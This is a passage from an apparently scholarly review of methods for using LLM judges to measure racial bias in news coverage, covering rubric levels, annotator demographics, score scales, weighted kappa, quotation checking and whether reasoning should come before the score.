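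A better rule would consider how the article presents the quotation. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), which studies whether systems that answer questions from political news sources pass on the sources' bias, takes this approach in its manual for human annotators. Under the manual, whether information is neutral depends on how it is presented and on the article's attitude to the evidence, not on its political importance. A rubric could similarly distinguish between racist quotations that the article endorses, challenges or repeats without comment. The model could then give one score for the newspaper's own language and another for its handling of quotations. Researchers who want to protect sensitive readers could add the two scores, while those who study journalism could keep them separate.

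The judge also has to be able to make this distinction, which philosophers call the difference between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using hateful statements and replies that refute them. GPT-4, the best model at the time, mistook a mention for a use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. When asked only whether a reply was hate speech, it wrongly said yes for 8.9%. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken the mention for a use, but only 4.5% of those in which it had recognized the mention.

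These figures come from an older model, and Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors by explaining the distinction in the prompt. News should also be easier to judge than online replies, because reporters usually name the speaker and online replies often lack quotation marks. But a judge that reads one paragraph at a time will miss the objections to the councillor's remark if they come in the next paragraph.

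Other systems make the opposite mistake and miss real prejudice. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested older kinds of classifier on misogynistic posts in a mixture of Hindi and English, using pairs in which one post used a slur and the other condemned it. The best classifier did not flag any of the 72 posts that condemned the slur, but it missed 14 of the 72 that used it. A researcher who tests a judge only on condemnations could choose one that overlooks real prejudice, so the test needs matched pairs like the two paragraphs about the councillor.

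A prompt can also include examples. Parry-Jones gave Claude examples that distinguish a party that speaks from a party that is the target, and told it to check its own answer. He then reviewed 50 of its classifications and agreed with 92% of them. This is encouraging for a study of news, although the sample was small and none of the cases concerned race.

### Whose reading should count?

Even with a clear definition and a rule for quotations, people still have to label the texts that researchers use to check the judge. Kuo and colleagues recruited their annotators through Prolific, an online platform, and don't describe the annotators' race or politics. Most research on whether these traits affect labels concerns hate speech and offensive posts, which are usually cruder than news.

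In the best-known study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts. Five of the posts were anti-Black without using slurs; in one, the writer asked why there was no white history month. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs (denial of racial inequality or resentment towards minorities) rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Conservatives also rated them as less racist than liberals did, with a correlation of −0.44.

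The annotators' own race mattered much less. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Only about 83 participants (13%) were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, the link with racist beliefs was in the same direction. The link is partly circular, since someone who believes that society favours minorities is unlikely to see racism in a complaint about white history month. But it means that a researcher can recruit equal numbers of Black and white annotators and still have a panel whose beliefs skew the results.

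More recent evidence also suggests that annotators' race has a real but small effect on their ratings. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 ratings of online comments about people of colour. White annotators gave very slightly higher hate-speech scores on average than annotators of colour. The two groups also reacted somewhat differently to the content of a comment, but this difference explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after accounting for the content and the average difference between the groups. White annotators seemed to respond more to openly violent vocabulary, and annotators of colour to material that depended on context. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki treat this finding as exploratory because the details changed when they repeated the analysis with a different way of representing words.

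Whether political views make people stricter or more lenient may depend on which group a text is about. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found a weak association between annotators' ideology and their use of the label "hate speech" (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), with Republicans using it more than other groups. Conservatives may see less hatred in posts about Black people and more in posts about groups they identify with.

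This could also explain why Wessel and colleagues found almost no effect of political orientation on ratings of news. Their articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If liberals judge right-wing articles more harshly and conservatives judge left-wing ones more harshly, the differences would largely cancel out when averaged across all articles, even if the two groups disagreed sharply about each one.

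In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) show how this kind of cancellation works and measure disagreement separately for each text. Their polarisation measure is 0 when the ratings form a single peak and rises to 1 when they form two equal peaks with nothing in between. If five of ten readers give a paragraph a 0 and the other five give it a 2, polarisation is 1. If five give a 0, three give a 1 and two give a 2, the readers disagree but polarisation is 0. They then test whether the split follows a characteristic such as race. In a simulated example about a misogynistic comment, polarisation is 0.62 among all annotators but 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so most of the split is between the sexes.

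Race and gender were each associated with polarisation in three of the four real datasets that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos studied. It is harder to tell what kind of associations these were, because the paper's formula gives the opposite sign from the one its explanation describes. In the two datasets with only five or six annotators for most texts, some of the polarisation didn't match any possible grouping of the annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 annotators per text are enough for a reasonably reliable result. With five votes per paragraph, as in the crime-news study, a researcher can see that readers disagreed but can rarely determine why.

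### The targeted group as the standard

One response is to give priority to the people the text is about. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *ModelCitizens*. They gathered 6,822 social media posts about eight groups, including Black, Asian, Latino and Muslim people, and added invented conversations around many of them. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders judged whether it would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

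People outside the targeted group gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. For posts about Muslims, outsiders gave higher ratings about as often as lower ones. Using the targeted group's ratings as the standard would therefore raise the amount of bias a study finds for some groups and lower it for others.

Agreement among all the annotators was low, with an alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. By a rough calculation, two random panels of three people from the same population would have disagreed on about a quarter of the posts, or slightly more, so the figure of 27.5% is weak evidence that membership matters. The direction of the differences is better evidence, since random disagreement would not consistently make one side's ratings higher.

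It is also unclear how this standard would work for news. An article about a robbery may mention a Somali suspect, a Pakistani shopkeeper and a white police officer, and bias against one of them may look like sympathy for another. Members of a group also do not all share one view. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, starts from the hypothesis that members of the same community often disagree about whether a text containing such words is hateful. If two Muslim readers disagree about a headline, the researcher needs a way to choose between their judgments.

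### Keeping disagreement or settling it

Some researchers believe a dataset should keep every annotator's answer, so that there is no need to choose. A majority vote gives the same label to a paragraph that three of five readers found biased and one that all five did. If only two of the five find bias, the vote discards their answers. Those two may be the only ones who understood the text because, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out, the people targeted by coded language can find it obvious when everyone else misses it. For example, most of a group of five white readers might miss an allusion that a Black reader would recognise at once.

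One argument for having trained coders apply a single standard is that content analysis should produce results that an editor can check and another team can repeat. Researchers who say that 3% of paragraphs are biased should therefore be able to state the rule those paragraphs broke, which a survey of readers' impressions can't provide. The rewritten codebook of Nakamura and colleagues suggests that some disagreement comes from unclear rules rather than from values. Inexperienced annotators may also be too quick to find a problem. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites earlier research in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had training.

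Training can also lead coders to agree on a bad rule. If a codebook says that a suspect's nationality is always relevant, well-trained coders will consistently miss the bias in stories that mention nationality only when the suspect is foreign. Only people who already accepted the rule would find the high alpha reassuring.

One approach checks whether a text breaks a stated rule, while the other measures how different people react to it. A stated rule is better for comparing news outlets, because the outlets need to know what researchers are accusing them of. But researchers should involve members of the affected groups when they write and test the rule, and publish the individual labels as well as the final ones so that readers can see which results depend on close votes. For a study of how coverage affects Muslim readers, those readers' own ratings are more relevant than any codebook.

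### Predicting what each reader would say

Hiring 20 annotators for every paragraph would be very expensive, so some researchers try to predict individual people's ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) predicts ratings of hate speech and toxicity from characteristics such as the annotator's education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. Prompting a language model is even cheaper. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) includes a prompt that describes an annotator's demographics and instructs the model to rate how offensive a comment is, from 1 to 5, from that person's point of view. A researcher could have a model score the same crime report from the point of view of a 60-year-old Black woman and of a 25-year-old white man.

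These predictions are least reliable for the people whose views a majority vote would have discarded. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets, including collections about hate speech and abuse. The methods used each annotator's past ratings instead of demographics. The more often a person disagreed with the other annotators, the worse the predictions were. The effect was modest. On a scale where the largest possible squared error is 1, the error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. Predictions were no better for people who had rated more texts, so collecting more ratings from dissenters may not solve the problem. The study left out language models, which were too expensive and did no better in preliminary tests.

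They suggest that dataset builders who want accurate predictions should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would improve predictions on average, but could do so by discouraging the unusual readings the method is supposed to preserve.

Demographic prompts that specify only age, sex and race also leave out a reader's beliefs about racism. In the data from Sap and colleagues, those beliefs predicted ratings of racism much better than race did. The model has to infer them from its associations with the group, which may be stereotypes. A score that a model gives "as a Muslim reader" is therefore a guess about how Muslims would rate the text, and checking it requires ratings from Muslim readers.

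## How many score levels should there be, and what do they mean?

Kuo and colleagues gave their models three possible scores. Other rubrics have two or six, and some LLM judges used outside news score from 0 to 100. The choice of scale matters because researchers interpret the numbers as levels of severity, and because a model may score the same text differently when only the numbers on the scale change.

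### What each scale assumes about severity

Shah and colleagues label racial bias as either 0 or 1, so a hint about a suspect's background and an open demand to deport his whole community would both get a 1. This is enough for a study that only counts biased articles, but the count depends on where the researcher draws the line between 0 and 1.

The crime-news scale from 0 to 2 adds a second boundary, between moderate and extreme bias. It assumes that all kinds of racial bias can be ranked by severity on a single scale, so that a subtle stereotype can be compared with an unbalanced choice of speakers.

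Wessel and colleagues used a 1-to-6 agreement scale, which measures how strongly readers agree that bias is present, not how severe it is. A reader who is certain that an article contains one mild stereotype can choose 6, while a reader who half suspects something much worse may choose 4. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which helps identify doubtful answers but doesn't measure severity either.

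A researcher can also count how many items on a checklist an article fails. With five indicators, like those in the Centre for Media Monitoring's report, the count would run from 0 to 5. One advantage is that an editor can dispute each point separately. But a count gives every indicator the same weight, so it measures how many faults an article has, not how serious they are. An article that fails only one indicator, by calling Somalis born criminals, would score 1, while a careless article with three small faults would score 3.

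The count also gives little information if the model doesn't judge the indicators separately. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles on four qualities in one answer. Its scores for two of them, coherence and factual consistency, had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A model that scored bias indicators this way would tend to fail an article on nearly all of them or on none. Asking about each indicator in a separate prompt would prevent one answer from influencing the next, but would cost more.

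### Is a 2 twice as bad as a 1?

Kuo and colleagues average the scores of each publisher's paragraphs. Averaging treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, but the rubric's level descriptions only rank the levels.

Suppose two newspapers publish 1,000 paragraphs each. The first has 40 paragraphs at level 1 (moderate bias) and none at level 2 (extreme bias), and the second has 20 at level 2 and none at level 1. Both average 0.04. If an extreme paragraph is five times as bad as a moderate one, the levels should count as 0, 1 and 5, and the second newspaper's average rises to 0.10. If an extreme paragraph is only slightly worse, level 2 should count for only slightly more than level 1, and the first newspaper has the higher average.

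In general, if level 1 is worth a and level 2 is worth b, the average is:

average = a × (share at level 1 or 2) + (b − a) × (share at level 2)

Suppose a rubric scores unbiased paragraphs 0, mildly biased ones above 0, and extremely biased ones higher still. A newspaper with a larger share of biased paragraphs and a larger share of extreme ones then has the higher average, whatever the spacing between the scores. When one newspaper has more biased paragraphs and the other has more extreme ones, the ranking depends on the spacing, which the rubric doesn't justify. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the share of paragraphs at each level.

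### Levels that share a description

A scale with more levels isn't necessarily more precise. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, published in August 2025, used a judge to score the explanations that language models gave for their answers to questions about social groups. Its scale runs from 0 to 5, with separate descriptions for no bias (0), slight bias (1), mild bias (2) and moderate bias (3). Levels 4 and 5 share the label "extreme bias" and a single description, which covers explicit, derogatory or strongly stereotypical statements, so the judge has no stated basis for choosing between them. If one outlet's articles averaged 4.2 and another's 4.8, the difference would have no defined meaning.

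The flaw did no harm in the study itself, which counted every score above 0 as biased. But that cutoff made the wording of level 1 very important. Level 1 includes acknowledging a stereotype without reinforcing it, which a newspaper does when it reports a councillor's racist remark and the objections to it. Such a report would score 1 and be counted as biased, in the same group as racist propaganda.

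One way to check the level descriptions is to hide the numbers and ask a colleague to put the descriptions in order. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) gave human raters a toxicity scale that might fail this check. Level 6 is explicit discrimination or a severe verbal attack, and level 7, the highest, is language that many people would probably find offensive or that constitutes hate speech. Many people would be offended by language much milder than a severe attack, so part of the level 7 description fits texts that belong at lower levels.

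### Why the middle level is the hardest

Vidgen and Yasseri (2018) used a three-level scale in *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media*. Three experts in British politics and prejudice refined their guidelines in two trials of 200 tweets each, then sorted 4,000 tweets. They labelled 3,106 not Islamophobic, 484 weakly Islamophobic and 410 strongly Islamophobic.

Overall agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.895 and a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.837. Vidgen and Yasseri also calculated Fleiss' kappa for each category. The experts, though well prepared, agreed least on the middle level, weak Islamophobia (0.737), and most on strong Islamophobia (0.907).

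One reason is that "weak", the middle level, borders two other levels, while "strong" borders only one, so a tweet near either border can cause disagreement about "weak". A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about seven in ten disagreements were between "none" and "weak", two in ten between "weak" and "strong", and fewer than one in ten between "none" and "strong". For a study of news, the border between "none" and "weak" matters most, because it determines how many articles the researchers report as biased.

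The middle level, weak Islamophobia, adds to the difficulty because its definition combines two different cases. Strong Islamophobia is explicit negativity towards all Muslims. Weak Islamophobia covers weakly expressed negativity towards all Muslims, such as a remark about how "different" they are, and explicit negativity towards some Muslims. The definition joins these with "and", although the examples make clear that either is enough. A text can therefore be rated weak rather than strong because its hostility is less open or because it targets fewer people. The middle level of the crime-news rubric also mixes different kinds of bias.

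Vidgen and Yasseri's example of a tweet about only some Muslims shares a story about a terrorist attack and stresses that the attacker is Muslim. Journalists writing a headline also choose whether to stress an attacker's religion. Whether doing so is biased depends on whether religion was relevant to the attack. A rubric can address this with a specific rule, but not with a general word like "weak".

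Vidgen and Yasseri used these labels to train a classifier, an older kind of program than a language model, and it had the same difficulty. Of 100 new tweets it labelled strong, 23 were actually weak, and of 100 it labelled weak, 22 were not Islamophobic.

### How models react to the scale itself

People also react to the form of a scale, but a model can change its scores because of details that few people would notice. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score chatbot answers from 1 to 5, using four existing collections of between 320 and 2,780 answers. They then changed one part of the prompt at a time and counted how many scores changed:

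- **Rubric order:** When the prompt listed the level descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its scores, depending on the collection. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changed 32% to 46%.
- **Score labels:** Replacing the numbers with the letters E to A changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. Roman numerals changed 16% to 23%.
- **Reference answer:** Adding a model answer that deserved a 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores across the five models.

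Most of these changes were probably small, since changing the order moved GPT-4o's scores by less than 0.3 points on average. On a scale from 0 to 2, however, a single step can change a paragraph's rating from unbiased to biased.

Some changes to the prompt improve a model's scoring. GPT-4o's scores correlated slightly better with human scores when the score descriptions were listed from 5 to 1, and including a reference answer worth full marks generally improved accuracy. But reference answers worth 1 to 4 pulled several models' scores towards the reference answer's score. If a bias prompt's only example is a level 1 paragraph, the model could similarly give too many 1s, so it is safer to include an example for every level.

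Li, Dou and colleagues didn't subtract the changes that would have occurred from running the same prompt twice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this correction in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, when they tested a more drastic change. They kept the criteria but reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant the worst quality. On a five-point scale, a reversed score r converts back to 6 − r. If a model follows the descriptions, its converted score should match the score it gives on the original scale.

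Each of seven models scored the texts in five collections twice with the normal scale and once with the reversed one. On summaries of news articles, GPT-4o mini's two normal-scale scores matched in 90.1% of cases, but its normal and reversed scores matched in only 65.2%. The difference of 24.9 percentage points shows how much reversing the scale affected scores beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, a difference of about 4 points. The difference was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and collection, and above two points in 30.

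For most of the models, the effect on summaries was smallest for factual consistency, which a model can check against the original article. It was larger for coherence and relevance, which need an overall impression. Kim and colleagues only hypothesise that criteria a model can check are more robust, and their results for safety don't fit the hypothesis well. If it is right, a judgement about "balanced representation" is more vulnerable to the effect than a judgement about whether a paragraph contains a slur.

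They suggest scoring each text twice, once with the scale reversed, and averaging the results. This brought the model's scores slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, though averaging any two runs might have produced part of the gain. This method would be easy to use with the crime-news rubric, where a reversed score r converts to 2 − r. A 1 stays a 1, but a model that kept using the usual meaning of the numbers would confuse no bias with extreme bias. Paragraphs that get different verdicts on the two scales are good candidates for human review.

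### Favourite numbers

Models also use some numbers far more than others. In 64,000 ratings of summaries on a scale from 1 to 100, Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave 90 and 95 very often, numbers like 92 much less often, and scores from 1 to 60 almost never. So in practice the models used far fewer than 100 levels.

Later research found the same tendency on shorter scales. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on chatbot responses and found that scores bunched near the top of scales from 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, with many ties. But judges don't all favour the same part of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters gave essays a 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings, while each of the five judges from a system called Jev gave those scores to at most 9.3% of essays on any criterion. In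 *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of law exams, the Haiku model used only two values on the graded scale, neither of them in the middle.

These results don't predict which score a judge of racial bias will overuse, because a high score means "good" on a quality scale and "bad" on a bias scale. But they do show why a researcher should compare how often the model and the human annotators use each level, since a judge that gives only 0s and 2s is effectively using a binary scale, even if its prompt defines more levels.

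### Which scale best matches human scores?

The experiments disagree, partly because they measure different things. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score summaries on several scales and compared its rankings with those of human experts using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on order. Tau averaged 0.428 for scores from 1 to 10, 0.383 for 1 to 100 and 0.339 for 1 to 5. Short scales produce more ties, which are a disadvantage when ranking texts.

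*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how close human and model scores were on three scales. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, which is 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10. Agreement was also highest on the 0 to 5 scale for ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements for testing detection of implicit hate speech (0.862, against 0.834 and 0.832), but the sample contained only 25 of these statements.

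Raters in this study could use fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers rather than how many levels there were. Its results are therefore not evidence for six levels. The six men on the panel also agreed less with one another on the scale from 0 to 10 than on the other two, which may explain part of that scale's poor result.

The study closest to the subject of racial bias is Vaugrante and Hagendorff's, in which ten recent models rated the toxicity of 521 sentences on four scales. Fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. After the models' scores were converted to that scale, their average error per sentence was 0.54 points with scores from 0 to 100, 0.56 with decimals from 0 to 1, 0.61 with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and 0.73 with whole numbers from −3 to 3. The two finer scales have an advantage here because the average of 15 human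 ratings is usually a fraction, which the two coarser scales can't match exactly.

For a single model and prompt, changing the scale could shift the average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points. The scale from −3 to 3 did worst because a model may give a harmless sentence a 0 to mean "neutral", but 0 is the middle of the scale and converts to a 4 out of 7. A bias scale should therefore start at 0 for no bias, as the one for crime news does.

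More detailed instructions reduced error more than finer scales did. The average error fell from 0.68 with a minimal prompt to 0.50 with one that described the levels in detail and included more examples. Clearing up the confusion over the −3 to 3 scale explains only part of this improvement. On the other three scales, the number of judges with an average error above half a point fell from 29 of 30 to 14 of 30.

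Changing the scale can change the scores of individual texts even when averages barely move. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini rated the same answers on 13 numerical scales. After conversion to a 0-to-100 range, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. The rate was 19.9% for tasks that needed judgement, such as rating writing, and 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers. Scores from two studies of news bias that use different scales are therefore not directly comparable, even after conversion.

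None of these experiments compared two, three and five levels for racial bias in news. A sensible rule is to use only as many levels as the researcher can describe distinctly and illustrate with examples. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use stored information about their users, similarly used three levels where the outcomes were failure, partial success and success, and five where finer differences in severity mattered. For the five-level scale, it also checked agreement between three judge models, which gave the same score in 40.0% of cases with five levels and 34.5% with six. This check favours short scales, though, because exact agreement tends to fall as levels are added.

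### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to ordered levels by giving each disagreement a weight:

κw = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

O is the observed share of texts with a particular pair of scores, E is the share expected by chance, and w is the weight of that pair. Linear weights equal the number of steps between the two scores, and quadratic weights equal the square of that number. On a scale from 0 to 2, a two-step disagreement therefore counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

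Suppose the reference labels for 100 paragraphs are 80 zeros, 10 ones and 10 twos. Judge A scores five of the zeros as 1 and five of the ones as 0. Judge B scores five of the zeros as 2 and five of the twos as 0. Both get the other 90 right.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.88 | 0.51 |

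Only the weighted versions show that Judge B's mistakes are worse. But 0.88 looks excellent for a judge that missed half of the moderately biased paragraphs. Weighting also assumes a distance between levels, as averaging does. A study should state its weights and publish a table of how often each human label received each model score.

Kuo and colleagues report kappa without mentioning weights. Their kappa and alpha are almost identical for every model, which suggests that both calculations treated the order of the levels the same way, but a reader can't tell whether they took that order into account.

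### When to merge levels

Kuo and colleagues merged levels 1 and 2 when they chose paragraphs to rewrite, which suited that purpose. A newspaper that wants to stop explicit racism before publication might instead merge levels 0 and 1 and look only for paragraphs scored 2.

The choice of which levels to merge can change which judge looks better. In the example, merging levels 1 and 2 gives both judges a kappa of 0.69, while merging levels 0 and 1 gives Judge A a perfect kappa of 1 and Judge B a kappa of 0.44.

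Merging levels helps most when people often confuse them. In Vidgen and Yasseri's data, merging none and weak would give a kappa of 0.907, the same as the kappa for strong Islamophobia. Merging weak and strong would give about 0.86, by the same rough calculation as before, because people would still have to make the difficult distinction between none and weak.

Where researchers draw the line between biased and unbiased text can also change the headline result. When Vidgen and Yasseri applied their classifier to 109,488 tweets from far-right accounts, it labelled 36,963 as weakly Islamophobic and 14,895 as strongly Islamophobic. They could therefore report that 47% of the tweets were Islamophobic, or that 14% were strongly so. Researchers should ask the model for all three levels (none, weak and strong), since they can merge levels later but can't split a binary label. They should also choose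 where to draw the line before they see which outlets that choice favours.

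## Do quoted evidence and justifications make a score more reliable?

Quoted evidence and justifications make a score easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. Users may prompt a model for the biased sentences, the reason they are biased, or the reasoning that leads to the score. The invented answer about the Alder Street robbery quoted biased sentences and gave justifications, but included no reasoning. Reasoning that the claim about young Somali men generalises but contains no slur might have led to a score of 1 instead of 2.

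A program can check whether the quoted sentence is in the article, and a person can compare the justification with the rubric and disagree with it. Reasoning can improve the score itself only if the model writes it before the score.

### Checking quotations against the source

Language models sometimes alter or invent the sentences they are supposed to copy. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) asked open models to copy the words that express emotion from transcripts of real speech. For three small models, 12% to 16% of the passages they returned were not in the text, even when the comparison ignored punctuation and capital letters. Two of the three, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, were among the six models that Kuo and colleagues tested on crime news. Kuo and colleagues' prompt forbids partial and paraphrased sentences, but they don't report checking whether the models followed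 this instruction.

Larger models can quote much more accurately. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on climate research papers and accepted a quotation if it was at least 80% similar to text in the source. The failure rate was 7.7% overall, but only 1.4% without evidence from tables and figures. News articles are mostly running text, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

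Approximate matching allows for harmless differences, but it can also miss a serious error. Suppose an article reports, "Police say the town's Somali residents commit no more robberies than anyone else." If the model leaves out the word "no", the quotation means the opposite but is still about 98% similar to the original by a common character-based measure.

Exact matching can instead reject genuine quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched descriptions of plants and animals for 5.4 million quotations given by a model and found 90.1% of them word for word. Many of the rest were genuine quotations that the search missed. Some came from a different part of the record, and others contained quotation marks, which the database stored with an added backslash. News stories contain many quotation marks, and JSON adds the same backslash, so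 a program should undo such changes before it compares the texts.

Researchers can also prevent invented quotations by numbering the sentences and asking the model for sentence numbers instead of quotations, but the model may still choose the wrong sentences. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. The best system had an F1 of 53.6 out of 100 for choosing the right words, and the best language model had 48.7.

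### Real quotations that aren't biased

Sampath and colleagues also measured how far models, crowd workers and trained annotators agree on which words count as evidence. Two trained students marked the emotional passages together, and the researchers compared the models' and crowd workers' choices with theirs. The table gives the F1 scores for these comparisons. For each text, the "best crowd answer" is the one closest to the students' out of three workers' answers, so its score doesn't describe any single worker.

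| | Single sentences | Passages of five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Average crowd worker | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Best crowd answer | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The five-sentence passages are closer to a news paragraph, and all the scores are lower on them. The models' scores dropped mainly because they marked emotion in neutral sentences, up to half of them in the worst cases. A bias judge with the same weakness might quote "Officers recovered the money an hour later" as evidence of bias, and searching the article for the quotation would not reveal the mistake.

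Some models also quoted too little. In a version of the task where they marked words within the text, two large Llama models often marked a single emotional word when the students had marked a longer phrase. The crime-news prompt avoids this by requiring full sentences, but then the reader may not know which part of the sentence is the problem. In the sentence about the suspect who took $300 from the register, only the words "a Somali refugee" are questionable. A specific justification can make this clear.

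### Bias with no sentence to quote

A judge can't quote what an article leaves out. If a newspaper reports Councillor Hale's claim that Somali families raise thieves but omits the police figures that contradict it, the judge can quote the claim but not the figures. Imbalance is also hard to show with quotations. To show that an article on policing relies on four white experts and no Black ones, the judge would have to quote four sentences that are individually harmless.

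The crime-news prompt accepts only sentences copied from the article as evidence. If researchers also discarded every score without a valid quotation, they would lose most findings that an article omitted something. A newspaper that uses loaded words would then look worse than one that misleads readers by leaving things out.

A second model used to check the evidence might reject a correct finding that a paragraph implies something racist without stating it. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that an LLM judge marked down interpretations that went beyond a speaker's literal words, even when human raters thought they were right. The judge also gave top marks to some interpretations that closely echoed the original but that people found weak.

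Measuring omission requires a standard from outside the text. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied whether chatbots leave religion out of everyday advice. Every answer leaves something out, so they first asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they expected a religious element in answers to 343 questions. They then chose the 150 questions where the models fell furthest short of these expectations, and had a judge give full marks for any mention of religion. All 27 models mentioned religion less than people expected, although choosing the questions this way exaggerates the gap.

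A news study could give the judge a list of facts from the police report or from other newspapers. The judge would check whether the article includes each one, which is much easier than noticing what is missing without a list. The researchers would have to defend their choice of facts, since a short article can reasonably leave some out.

### Does it matter whether the score or the reason comes first?

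The crime-news prompt asks for the score before the evidence and the justification, so neither can influence it. Reasoning models work through a problem in a separate text before they begin the answer, so their score may follow a long analysis. But the justification is written separately, after the score, and may give different reasons from those in the analysis.

Whether a model writes its reasons before or after the score can have a large effect on the score. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had models score dialogues and found that an early version of GPT-4 gave an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The difference shrank when the researchers removed some special rules from the prompt. These averages don't show which order is more accurate, but a shift like this in a study of news would change how much bias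 researchers report.

Later experiments disagree about whether reasoning first is better:

- *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with and without their built-in reasoning. Reasoning raised their accuracy as judges by about 10 percentage points and took less than twice as much computation.
- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give a verdict without an explanation. This generally made their verdicts less consistent on easier material. On harder material, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly.
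- *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 2, like the one for crime news, and found that scores agreed better with human annotators when the model gave them before the explanation. Leaving out the explanation also cut the length of each answer from about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) to 10.

The disagreement may arise partly because some models are trained to reason and others are only told to explain themselves. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tested both kinds on English and Slovene texts graded by reading level. For two models with built-in reasoning, turning it on raised quadratic weighted kappa by an average of 0.186. For two models without it, asking for an analysis before the score lowered kappa by 0.027. Asking for the analysis in one request and the score in a second lowered kappa by 0.045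 across all four models. The first two results come from different models, so the type of reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

Giving the models one example for each score level noticeably improved how well they ranked texts when they answered directly, but helped much less when they were already reasoning. Long reasoning may make scores less repeatable. When Thieffry and Martinc ran their best model twice on the same 567 texts, with randomness turned off but on different hardware, 11.3% of its answers changed without examples and 23.1% changed with one example per level. They think tiny numerical differences built up over hundreds of words, but they couldn't rule out an unrecorded change to the prompt.

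Whether reasoning helps also depends on the type of judgement. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that it helped judges on tasks that needed step-by-step verification, such as mathematics. It made little difference when the answer was obvious, and it sometimes made judgements worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. A judge probably doesn't need to reason at length to recognise a racial slur. It may need to when deciding whether a suspect's nationality is relevant to a crime, but the reasoning might also lead it to find bias in a neutral report.

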